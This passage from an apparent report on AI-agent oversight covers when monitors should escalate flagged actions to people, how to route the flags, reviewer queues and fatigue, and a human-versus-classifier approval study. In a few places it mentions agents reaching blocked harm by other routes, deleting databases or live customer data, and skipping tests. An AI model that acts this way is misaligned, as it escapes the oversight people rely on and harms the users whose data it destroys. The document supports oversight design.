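The second row matters for the company with 1,009 flags. Allowing them all would cost it $900,000 a day, and blocking them all would cost $500,000 in disrupted work. Sending them to reviewers who catch 90% would cost about $100,000. With reviewers who catch 20%, the cost would be about $730,000, which is less than allowing everything but more than blocking everything. A company that doesn't know its reviewers' *r* therefore can't tell whether escalation is saving it money.

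This also helps explain why Claude Code's auto mode mostly blocks. A denied agent can often finish its task another way, so *B* is small, and when *B* is smaller than *c*, asking a person is never worth it. But if the agent's other route leads to the same harm, the block only delays the loss. Auto mode turns to the user after repeated denials, which is a reasonable response to that problem.

### Learning when to hand over

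The cost rule takes *p* and *r* as given. Two lines of machine learning research, selective classification and learning to defer, try to learn from data which cases a model should hand over.

In selective classification, a model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. The idea dates from the 1950s, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern networks. The user sets a maximum error rate and how certain they want to be that the model will stay within it. The algorithm then ranks a labelled sample by the network's confidence and searches for a cut-off that keeps a statistical bound on the error rate within the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. When the network abstained on the least certain 22%, the algorithm could guarantee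 an error rate of at most 1% on the rest.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a target error rate because costs are often hard to state, and they give the example of pricing an autopilot's disengagement. This difficulty is a fair objection to the cost rule. Their guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, a condition that agents often break. An agent with a new tool or a new kind of task may not meet it.

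The method also doesn't account for the accuracy of whoever receives the abstentions. If a person takes that 22% of images and gets half of them wrong, the combined error rate is about 12%, nearly twice the network's error rate if it had classified every image alone.

Learning to defer also accounts for how well the person would handle each case. Madras and his co-authors give the example of a melanoma-screening model that is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Selective classification would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper proves that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every abstention, is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every example. The paper treats the human as a black box that the designer can't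 change and that has information the model lacks, such as the results of further tests. Its experiments used simulated human decision-makers.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give an exact rule for when a system should defer. If there is no penalty for asking, it should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the model's best answer. A model that is 70% sure should keep a case that the expert would get right 60% of the time, and a model that is 97% sure should defer on one that the expert would get right 99% of the time. The rule can also include a penalty for asking. To train the system, they add a "defer" output to the network and reward it for choosing that output on examples the expert got right.

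They also show why training the model first and comparing confidence afterwards can be a mistake. In their toy example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the data has to fit both groups at once and does badly on each. A model trained together with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and does well on the smaller one.

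This specialisation is risky if the expert isn't always there. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that such a model is worst on the cases it would normally hand over, and it has to decide those cases itself when staff are away. They therefore train the model and the deferral rule separately, which seems the safer choice for any company whose reviewers aren't always available.

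### When there are more cases than reviewers can judge

Ordinary learning to defer doesn't account for limits on how many cases each person can review. If one analyst is better than the model and all the other analysts, its optimal policy is to send that person every case. Alves and colleagues built a three-part system to avoid this. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud. Another model, trained on past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. An optimiser then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's quota. The system can weight missed fraud and false accusations differently, and the quotas can change from day to day without retraining.

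In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts were simulated because no large public dataset records many people's decisions on the same cases. The gain therefore depends on how well the simulation imitates human mistakes.

A quota also changes the cost rule. Suppose the company with 1,009 flags can review only 500. Each review still takes $10 of staff time, but it also prevents another flag from being reviewed. An average flag is worth about $800 in prevented losses, so the effective cost of a review can be closer to $800 than to $10. The company should rank its flags by *p* × *r* × *L* (less the expected cost of wrongful stops) and review the top 500. If it uses a fixed threshold that ignores the quota, chance or order of arrival will determine which flags get reviewed.

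Reviewers' performance also changes during the day, as the radiologists' did. Mou and colleagues designed a system that tracks whether an expert's recent decisions were right and defers less to the expert when accuracy starts to fall. Somebody has to verify the decisions soon after they are made, which may be realistic in image labelling, but a company may not learn for weeks that an approval was a mistake. For this reason, they tested the system with late, wrong and missing feedback, again using simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models performance as a function of workload.

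| Approach | What it assumes about the human |
| --- | --- |
| Selective classification (Geifman and El-Yaniv) | Nothing, not even that the human does better than the model |
| Learning to defer (Madras and colleagues; Mozannar and Sontag) | A fixed pattern of strengths and errors, and no limit on cases |
| Deferral with workload limits (Alves and colleagues) | A fixed pattern for each analyst, and a known quota |
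| Deferral under drift (Mou and colleagues) | Reliability that varies over time, and feedback on past decisions |

### Cases that a risk score misses

All these methods decide on the basis of how likely somebody is to be right. Sometimes a case needs a person for another reason.

An irreversible action may be no more likely to be harmful than a reversible one, but its *L* is larger because nobody can undo it. At a loss of $100, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions is worth $10 only when *p* exceeds 11%. At $10 million the threshold is about one in a million, and no monitor can reliably distinguish a risk that small from zero. It makes sense to escalate all such actions regardless of score, but the category has to be narrow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, and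 gives an email to a customer as an example. At a million actions a day, that would be 8,000 cases and 667 hours of review, eight times the load from the monitor's flags. It is therefore more useful to escalate only actions that are both irreversible and expensive.

A monitor may give a low risk score to a kind of action it has never seen, and that score means little because nobody has checked the monitor's accuracy on such actions. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* therefore supplements confidence with other inputs, including an indicator for missing evidence and another for gaps in the policy. A company could do something similar for agents by escalating the first use of a new tool, or the first action on a system that no agent has used before.

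An agent may also lack permission for an action, such as deleting an old database, even when it correctly predicts that the action will save money and break nothing. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes that designers declare in advance what an application's agents may do, in a "behavioral envelope", and that separate software enforce these limits so they don't depend on the agent's self-restraint. The same specification includes checkpoints where work pauses until a person gives permission or other input. Software can look up whether an agent has permission, so permission shouldn't be a factor in a risk score. When an agent lacks permission, escalation makes sense if somebody can grant it. Otherwise, the system should block the action.

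Value conflicts are harder. Suppose a manager asks an agent to search an employee's messages for the source of a leak. Even if the agent could carry out the search perfectly and everyone agreed on what it would find, they could still disagree about whether the leak justifies the intrusion. Neither more data nor a high confidence score would settle this.

The reviewer needs to know which of these reasons applies. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a screening system that sends a case to human review either when its algorithm can't settle on a label or when the model is confident that a specialist should look. The system flags both kinds of case the same way, which the paper lists as a weakness because clinicians would learn more from a flag that included the reason. A clinician might start by gathering more information if the label was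 unsettled, and by acting if the model was confident.

### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also stop and bring a problem to a person itself, without waiting for a monitor to escalate it. The agent has information that a monitor may lack, such as the options it considered and rejected. But the PocketOS case suggests that an agent may not ask when it most needs to.

The best data on how often agents stop come from Anthropic, which studied about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons on each side were as follows:

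| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect diagnostics or the results of tests | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
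| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of Claude's stops are ordinary collaboration. Only the requests for approval look much like escalation, and many of those may be routine too. So the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it reports problems.

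Anthropic reads the rise with complexity as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, and it adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The caution is justified. If Claude made ten times as many serious mistakes on complex tasks, asking twice as often would be far too little. The interruptions are more informative, because in nearly a third of them a person supplied context or a correction that Claude had not stopped to ask for. (Claude also did the classifying, so the percentages are approximate.)

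Escalations from agents matter more when people watch less closely. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight language models judge when to ask a person, using decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or label a comment toxic. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, asked it for a prediction, and then asked whether to act on that prediction or escalate. They used the answers to work out the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

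That threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that they would tend to escalate even when certain they were right. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. A company that swaps one model for another may therefore send its reviewers more cases than they can handle, or almost none, even if its escalation rules stay the same.

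The researchers also estimated how accurate the models assumed they were when they weren't told their actual accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. An overconfident agent escalates too rarely even if its threshold for escalating is set perfectly.

Instructions helped some models. When a mistake cost four times as much as a review, the right policy was to escalate below 75% accuracy. GPT-5-mini followed it in 65% of cases by default and in 87% when the researchers stated the costs and let it reason for longer. Stating the costs barely helped the smaller Qwen3.5-9B without longer reasoning. Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation brought it to nearly 100%, even on a type of task that wasn't in its training. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. When it didn't, the trained model made one up, and its score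 fell to about 84%. Agents doing real work aren't given this figure, and the experiment doesn't establish whether a model that has learned the escalation calculation can also estimate its own chance of being wrong.

These are small models by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, an agent's requests should add to a monitor's flags, not replace them. A company can check how much the requests add by taking the problems that its monitor caught and reviewers confirmed, and counting how many the agent had already raised.

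### Three simulated reviewers and 125 actions

The cost rule gives an exact threshold, but there may not be one correct answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the study of 125 agent actions, reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The reviewers were three personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance.

The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. If these labels became company policy, 38 actions would go to a person under the pragmatic persona's labels and 80 under the cautious persona's, more than twice as many from the same evidence. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, but the pragmatic persona agreed less with both, with a kappa of 0.42 with the cautious persona and 0.47 with the compliance one.

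In this study, a difference in risk tolerance alone was enough to move a large share of cases across the line. Some of the disagreement was there by design, because the personas were given different attitudes to risk, so 0.52 is not an estimate of how much human reviewers disagree. Real colleagues who share training and a written policy might agree more, but they might also disagree about things that three versions of one model would all judge the same way.

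The study also looked for the cheapest threshold for an automated guard. It charged 50 points for allowing an action that should be blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval and 1 for a false alarm. The cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, and to miss no dangerous action the guard had to flag nearly all the safe ones too. This says little about ordinary traffic. The author chose hard cases on purpose, and by the author's own labels 83 of the 125 needed approval or a block. With the same costs, an action that is either safe or forbidden is worth escalating once the chance that it is forbidden passes 2%, and nearly all of a company's daily actions would fall well below that. If the author had charged 5 points for a forbidden action instead of 50, the threshold would be 20%. (The study separately models reviewers who tire as cases pile up, in which case *r* falls as a company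 escalates more.)

A threshold can be correct for a given set of costs, but somebody has to choose those costs. The pragmatic and cautious personas could agree on every probability and still disagree about *L* and *B*. The study limits the argument to subjective judgements of this kind and excludes areas such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out and a company can measure who predicts it better.

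To find out how much its staff disagree about which flags need a person, a company can ask several of them to label the same hundred flags independently. It can then test a threshold against the labels they agree on. Adjusting the threshold won't resolve their disagreements, so someone with the authority to accept losses on the company's behalf has to decide which losses to risk.

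## Who receives the case, and how long it waits

Once a system decides that a flag needs a person, it has to route the case to someone with the knowledge to understand it, the authority to decide it and the time to do so before the deadline.

Often no single person has all of these. Suppose that at three in the morning an agent proposes to delete a database. The engineer who built the database knows whether anything still depends on it, but is asleep. The support engineer on duty is awake but has never worked with it. The head of engineering has the authority to decide, and would probably approve whatever the other two recommended.

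Companies can avoid this problem by separating the authority to pause a command from the authority to approve it. Pausing a command for an hour usually does little harm, so whoever answers first can be allowed to do it. If the command would permanently delete data, approval can wait for the engineer who knows the database. The person on duty then only needs to know enough to see that something may be wrong.

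### The person notified, the person who judges and the person answerable

When a case is escalated, someone has to receive the message, someone has to read the evidence and decide, and someone has to explain the result afterwards. The person who has to explain it is often a manager who wrote the rules or set the staffing. It's fine for one employee to fill all three roles in a small company. Problems start when a company fills one role and assumes it has filled the others. Knight Capital, for example, notified a whole group with 97 emails but made nobody in it responsible for deciding.

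*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a flag without a named decision owner as "only a notification", which can sit unread, be passed between teams or leave an agent suspended indefinitely. The owner must be able to reject the work, ask for more evidence, narrow what the agent may do, or let it resume. The book suggests testing this by sending a real rejection through the escalation route to see whether the agent stops.

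The monitor's job is to flag actions that somebody should look at, and the reviewer's job is to decide whether they are harmful. If the monitor's message presents an action as already proven harmful, the monitor has in effect made the decision and the reviewer is only approving it.

### How security teams sort their alerts

A security operations centre is the team that watches a company's computers for break-ins. It receives far more alerts than its experts could investigate, so it commonly sorts them in tiers:

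- **First-line analysts** open each alert and check it against basic context, such as whether an employee who logged in from Brazil is on a trip there. They close the alert or pass it on.
- **Investigators** take what is left. They work out what happened and which machines and accounts it affected.
- **An incident commander** takes charge of a serious incident. The commander assigns the work and approves disruptive steps such as taking a service offline, usually without doing any of the technical investigation.

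A severity level determines where a case goes and how fast somebody must respond. A scheme for AI agents might look like this (the times are invented, and each company would set its own):

| Severity | Example | Who receives it | First response within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An agent is deleting live customer data | Incident commander, by phone | 5 minutes |
| 2 | A running agent has found an administrator's password | Investigator on duty, by page | 15 minutes |
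| 3 | A paused agent wants to change a shared configuration | Owner of that system, in a queue | 1 hour |
| 4 | An agent skipped a test in a private copy of the code | First-line reader | Next working day |

These targets cover only the first response. A team can acknowledge every severe case within five minutes and still take four hours to decide it, so it's worth tracking the time to decision as well.

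Much of this carries over to AI agents. Staff can agree on severity levels before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to understate how serious it is. The software can automatically page a second person if the first doesn't answer. In many security teams, first-line analysts can disconnect an infected laptop without asking permission, the same split of authority as in the database example.

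Cases from agents will often go to software first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. Fixed rules catch exact violations, such as a write outside an allowed folder. A model handles cases that need context, and another agent reads the live record when the problem lies in a sequence of steps. People are responsible for the final verdict. This ordering comes from one practitioner's account, and nobody has measured whether it works better than the alternatives.

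Other parts carry over badly. A security analyst can disconnect a laptop without knowing what its owner was working on, but whether an agent was wrong to delete something often depends on what the user wanted. The user knows this but also wants the task finished and may have caused the problem with a careless instruction. It seems best to ask the user for the facts and leave the decision to whoever owns the system at risk.

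Tiers also add waiting time. If each of three tiers has a 45-minute queue, a case that passes through all of them waits two and a quarter hours before anyone with the authority to decide it starts reading. That delay is tolerable in a human investigation of a break-in, which may run for days. But an agent can do a lot in two hours if it keeps working while it waits for a decision, and it loses much of its value to the user if it stops. Agent cases that obviously need a specialist should therefore skip the first tiers.

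### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer who opens a case knows only what the case file contains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists what every escalation should include, based partly on the author's rules for when their own fleet of agents may wake them up. The file should name the decision owner, state what is at stake, and include a question that the owner can answer in one line. It should contain the evidence, the options, a recommendation, and the reason the software can't decide alone. It should also state which work has stopped and what event will restart it.

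This invented example applies the list to one flag. A user has asked an agent to cut storage costs in the test environment. The agent proposes deleting a storage volume labelled "test", and a monitor flags the command because a live service read from that volume this morning.

| | Bad file | Good file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision owner | A chat channel with 40 members | Database engineer on duty; platform lead after 10 minutes |
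| Question | "Please review" | "Delete the volume orders-archive?" |
| Stakes | "Risk score 0.87" | Two years of customer orders; newest backup is 40 days old |
| Evidence | Link to a 6,000-line transcript | The user's request, the exact command, and the log entry from the live service at 09:42 |
| Options | Approve or reject | Reject; approve; back up the volume first, then approve; ask the user |
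| Recommendation | None | Reject, and ask the user which volumes they meant |
| Why software can't decide | Missing | The label and the access log disagree, and no rule ranks one above the other |
| What has stopped | Nothing | All commands on this volume; the agent's other work continues |
| What restarts it | Unclear | An approval tied to this exact command |
| Deadline and default decision | None | 10:30, then the software cancels the command |

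A reviewer who receives a poorly prepared case file has to either redo the monitor's work or trust its score. The agent also keeps running while the case waits, so it may delete a storage volume before anyone in the channel opens the transcript.

An engineer's approval should apply only to the exact command they reviewed, because the agent may revise its plan while it waits.

The agent's recommendation is the most debatable item on the list, because a reviewer may simply accept it. For consequential decisions where people are likely to check too little, the book advises getting the reviewer's own judgement before revealing the recommendation. That probably adds some time to each case, but it makes the reviewer's agreement more informative.

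When a judgement call can wait, the author's agents record it for the morning. They wake the author only for suspected wrong calls and for questions of scope or trust. The design is reasonable, but the author hasn't yet measured whether it saves attention or lets more defects through.

### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

Suppose cases reach one reviewer at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can judge μ an hour. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The average wait before the reviewer opens a case is

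mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

In the standard model behind this formula, many reviews are short, a few are long, and the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. The average number of cases already with the reviewer, including the one on the screen, is ρ/(1 − ρ). A new case waits for all of them, and each takes 1/μ hours on average, so multiplying the two gives the formula.

For a reviewer who needs five minutes per case, and so can judge 12 an hour, the waits are:

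| Cases an hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 2% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 17% |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes | 49% |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes | 70% |

Increasing arrivals from 10.8 to 11.4 cases an hour, a rise of less than 6%, more than doubles the wait. At 12 an hour, the queue grows without limit. A manager who wants an average wait of 15 minutes has to accept that the reviewer will be idle a quarter of the time, which may be hard to justify in a budget.

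Now suppose each case has a 30-minute deadline. At 10.8 cases an hour, about half the cases would expire before the reviewer opened them, and the default decision would apply without human review. The real share would be lower, since each expired case leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the rest. A company could honestly describe this as human review of every flag, even though no human reviewed many of them.

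Bad case files also make the queue longer. If they double the reading time to ten minutes, the reviewer can judge only 6 cases an hour. An arrival rate of 6 an hour, which gave a five-minute wait before, now produces a queue that never clears. Reviewers could shorten the queue by reading faster, but alert fatigue among security analysts suggests that their judgement would suffer.

When two reviewers each receive 10.8 cases an hour in separate queues, cases wait 45 minutes on average. If the reviewers share one queue, the average falls to about 21 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But both must then be able to judge every case. Sending database cases only to the database expert improves decisions but lengthens waits, so it makes sense to reserve the expert for cases that a generalist would often get wrong.

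The company with 1,009 flags a day, from the earlier example, receives about 42 an hour if they arrive evenly. Three reviewers can judge only 36 an hour, so they would fall further behind every hour. Four reviewers sharing a queue would keep the average wait to about seven minutes. If the company leaves a single reviewer on an eight-hour night shift, about 240 cases will be unread when the morning staff arrive.

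### Bursts, priorities and cases that nobody reaches

Agents don't raise flags as independently as the formula requires. Thousands of them may share a model, a prompt and a set of tools, so one faulty update can make them all raise the same flag at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 likewise led Waymo's driverless cars to send a burst of requests to its remote staff.

Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and 24 extra cases arrive together. If the reviewer normally gets 6 cases an hour, there is room for 6 more, and the backlog clears in about four hours. If the reviewer normally gets 10.8, there is room for only 1.2 more, and the backlog takes about 20 hours to clear, even though the average load looked manageable in both cases. Software can help by grouping identical flags into one case, but somebody should check a few flags in each group in case one is a different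 problem that looks the same.

A priority rule lets reviewers handle urgent cases first. If 1.2 of the 10.8 cases the reviewer receives each hour are urgent, and the reviewer always takes those next, urgent cases wait 5 minutes on average and the others wait 50. Without the rule, the average wait is 45 minutes for both. The much shorter wait for urgent cases easily justifies the small delay to the others, but this depends on keeping the urgent category small. If half of all cases count as urgent, those wait about 8 minutes and the rest wait 82.

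Reviewers should start with the cases where an hour's delay would do the most damage, adjusted for how long each case takes to review. Severity alone is a poor guide to this order, because a severe case gets little worse while it waits if its agent has stopped in a safe state, whereas a milder case may get worse every minute if its agent is still running.

When a reviewer is overloaded, low-priority cases may wait forever, which engineers call starvation. Suppose 13 cases an hour reach a reviewer who can judge 12 and takes urgent cases first. The urgent cases still get an answer in under six minutes, so a dashboard that tracks only those shows no problem, while the backlog of other cases grows by 24 a day. This is dangerous in oversight because a monitor's initial severity rating can be wrong, and a serious case marked as minor may never be reviewed.

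Two common ways to keep old cases from being passed over are to raise a case's priority as it ages and to reserve a share of reviews, such as every fifth, for the oldest case waiting. Neither lets reviewers handle more cases, so if cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, the company has to hire more reviewers, flag fewer cases, or decide openly which cases it will leave to the default decision.

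### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account, had people review it, and decided not to tell the police. Most of this report's cases concern AI agents, but in this one the danger came from a human user. Getting the case to the right people was also harder, because those best placed to act worked outside the company.

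OpenAI and its critics agree on the basic facts. In June 2025 the company's abuse detection identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to law enforcement. They banned the account but didn't refer it, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

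Who argued for what inside OpenAI is less certain. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees had raised concerns and considered alerting the authorities. Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that, according to the Journal, roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact Canadian police, and the company's leadership decided against it.

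A complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral and that the company rejected the recommendation twice out of concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the release of the conversations, so outsiders should be able to assess for themselves the material the reviewers had.

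If the complaint is accurate, the people who had read the conversations recommended one thing and someone with more authority chose another. That can be legitimate, since a senior person may weigh privacy and consistency across many cases. But whoever overrules the reviewers should first read the same evidence, and should have to record a reason.

#### What the police knew

OpenAI's staff could read Van Rootselaar's conversations, but the police had other information. They had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). A reviewer in California could have taken violent messages from a stranger as fiction or bravado, while an officer who had already removed guns from the house might have read them very differently.

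Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already had grounds for concern, and their earlier visits hadn't prevented it. Still, OpenAI was judging credibility without the most relevant facts, which it could get only by contacting the police.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to recognise the limits of their control. The paper is about agents that deal with other companies' agents, but the advice also applies here. OpenAI could close an account but could do nothing about guns in a house. Even the ban had limited effect, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had made her name public. A company may treat a case as finished once it bans the user, even though the danger continues where the company no longer monitors it.

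#### The word "imminent"

Edelson quotes OpenAI's policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months after the flag, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly could have concluded that it wasn't imminent.

A security team would use a threat's seriousness and credibility to decide whether somebody should look at it, and its urgency to decide how quickly. OpenAI's rule used urgency to decide whether to tell the police at all. OpenAI could instead have sent them a credible threat with no date as a non-emergency report, for an officer to compare with existing records within a few days.

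The argument for requiring imminence is that far more users write about violence than are about to commit it. Without some such limit, a company could end up reporting novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts. I think this justifies a high standard for credibility. It is a weaker reason to ignore a threat that meets that standard just because its date is unknown.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on its automated thresholds.

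That admission was easier to make with hindsight, but it suggests that the rule for judging the flag was at fault, since the detection had worked. OpenAI may also have started loosening its criteria before the attack, because O'Leary's letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, describes work with experts that began "several months ago". A company that lowers a threshold should recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one. If the new criteria were in place in time, such a check might have found this account while a warning could still have helped.

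#### Missed warnings and false reports

The cost rule for escalation applies here, but its quantities are much harder to agree on. If preventing one attack is worth 1,000 mistaken police visits, and the police would prevent half of the attacks they hear about, reporting is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds about 1 in 500. At that threshold, the police would mistakenly visit up to 500 people for each real attacker. Someone who thinks preventing an attack is worth only 50 mistaken visits would set the threshold at about 1 in 26.

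Mistaken police visits can do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and a teenager may have a record of the visit for years. Users who expect a chatbot company to report them may stop mentioning violent thoughts, and the company then can't direct them to help. The police also have a queue, so many weak referrals would delay their response to strong ones.

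OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it also gave no baseline. Its regular safety reports begin only in early 2027. To judge whether 200 is too many or far too few, an outsider would need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how often somebody overruled a recommendation to refer, and how many referrals the police found useful. Other companies have disclosed less. Anthropic reported two conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

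The law doesn't yet settle who is responsible. OpenAI has asked a US judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Stacey relies on a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. A hearing on the motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027, a year and a day after the shooting.

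## Reviewers' attention under load

The queueing formula above assumes that reviewers are equally accurate however busy they are. If that assumption fails, a short queue can be a bad sign, because reviewers may be clearing cases quickly by deciding them without reading them.

### Fatigue, habituation and vigilance

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) use *alert fatigue* to mean analysts' tendency to miss real attacks when false alerts overwhelm them. Analysts get more false alarms than they have time for, so they skim, skip or close alerts in bulk.

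*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps repeating without consequence. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless prompts may approve the next one before reading it, even when they aren't busy.

*Vigilance decline* is a drop in a person's ability to detect rare events during a long watch. It can affect someone who sees very few alerts, such as a night guard watching a screen where nothing happens.

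These problems often occur together, but they call for different remedies:

| Problem | Typical sign | Remedy it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert fatigue | Unread cases and bulk closures | Fewer and better flags, or more staff |
| Habituation | Fast approvals, even when there is time to read | Less repetition, and prompts that look different when more is at stake |
| Vigilance decline | Accuracy falls during a shift and recovers after a break | Shorter shifts, breaks and planted test cases |

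A remedy for one attention problem can make another worse. If a company cuts a reviewer's flags to two a day but still expects constant attention, it relieves alert fatigue but makes vigilance decline more likely.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people check a coding agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

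The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
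| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught 6, so they did worst on the commands where a second opinion would have been most useful.

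Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They caught about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The decline looks like habituation, though tiredness would produce the same pattern. Some of it may also be a selection effect, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't report placing the dangerous command at random.

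Testers' low catch rate at the start matters more than its later decline. They missed 83% of dangerous commands while still fresh, so keeping everyone at that level would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Either they were already in the habit of approving prompts when they arrived, or something other than fatigue caused the misses.

#### How far the result carries

Anthropic makes the classifier that did better, and it published the result to justify making auto mode the default. The sample is large enough that chance isn't a concern (a 95% interval for the testers runs from about 12% to 16%), but Anthropic chose the commands. It also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% on this test.

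The test environment could bias the result in either direction. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have cared less than they would at work. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

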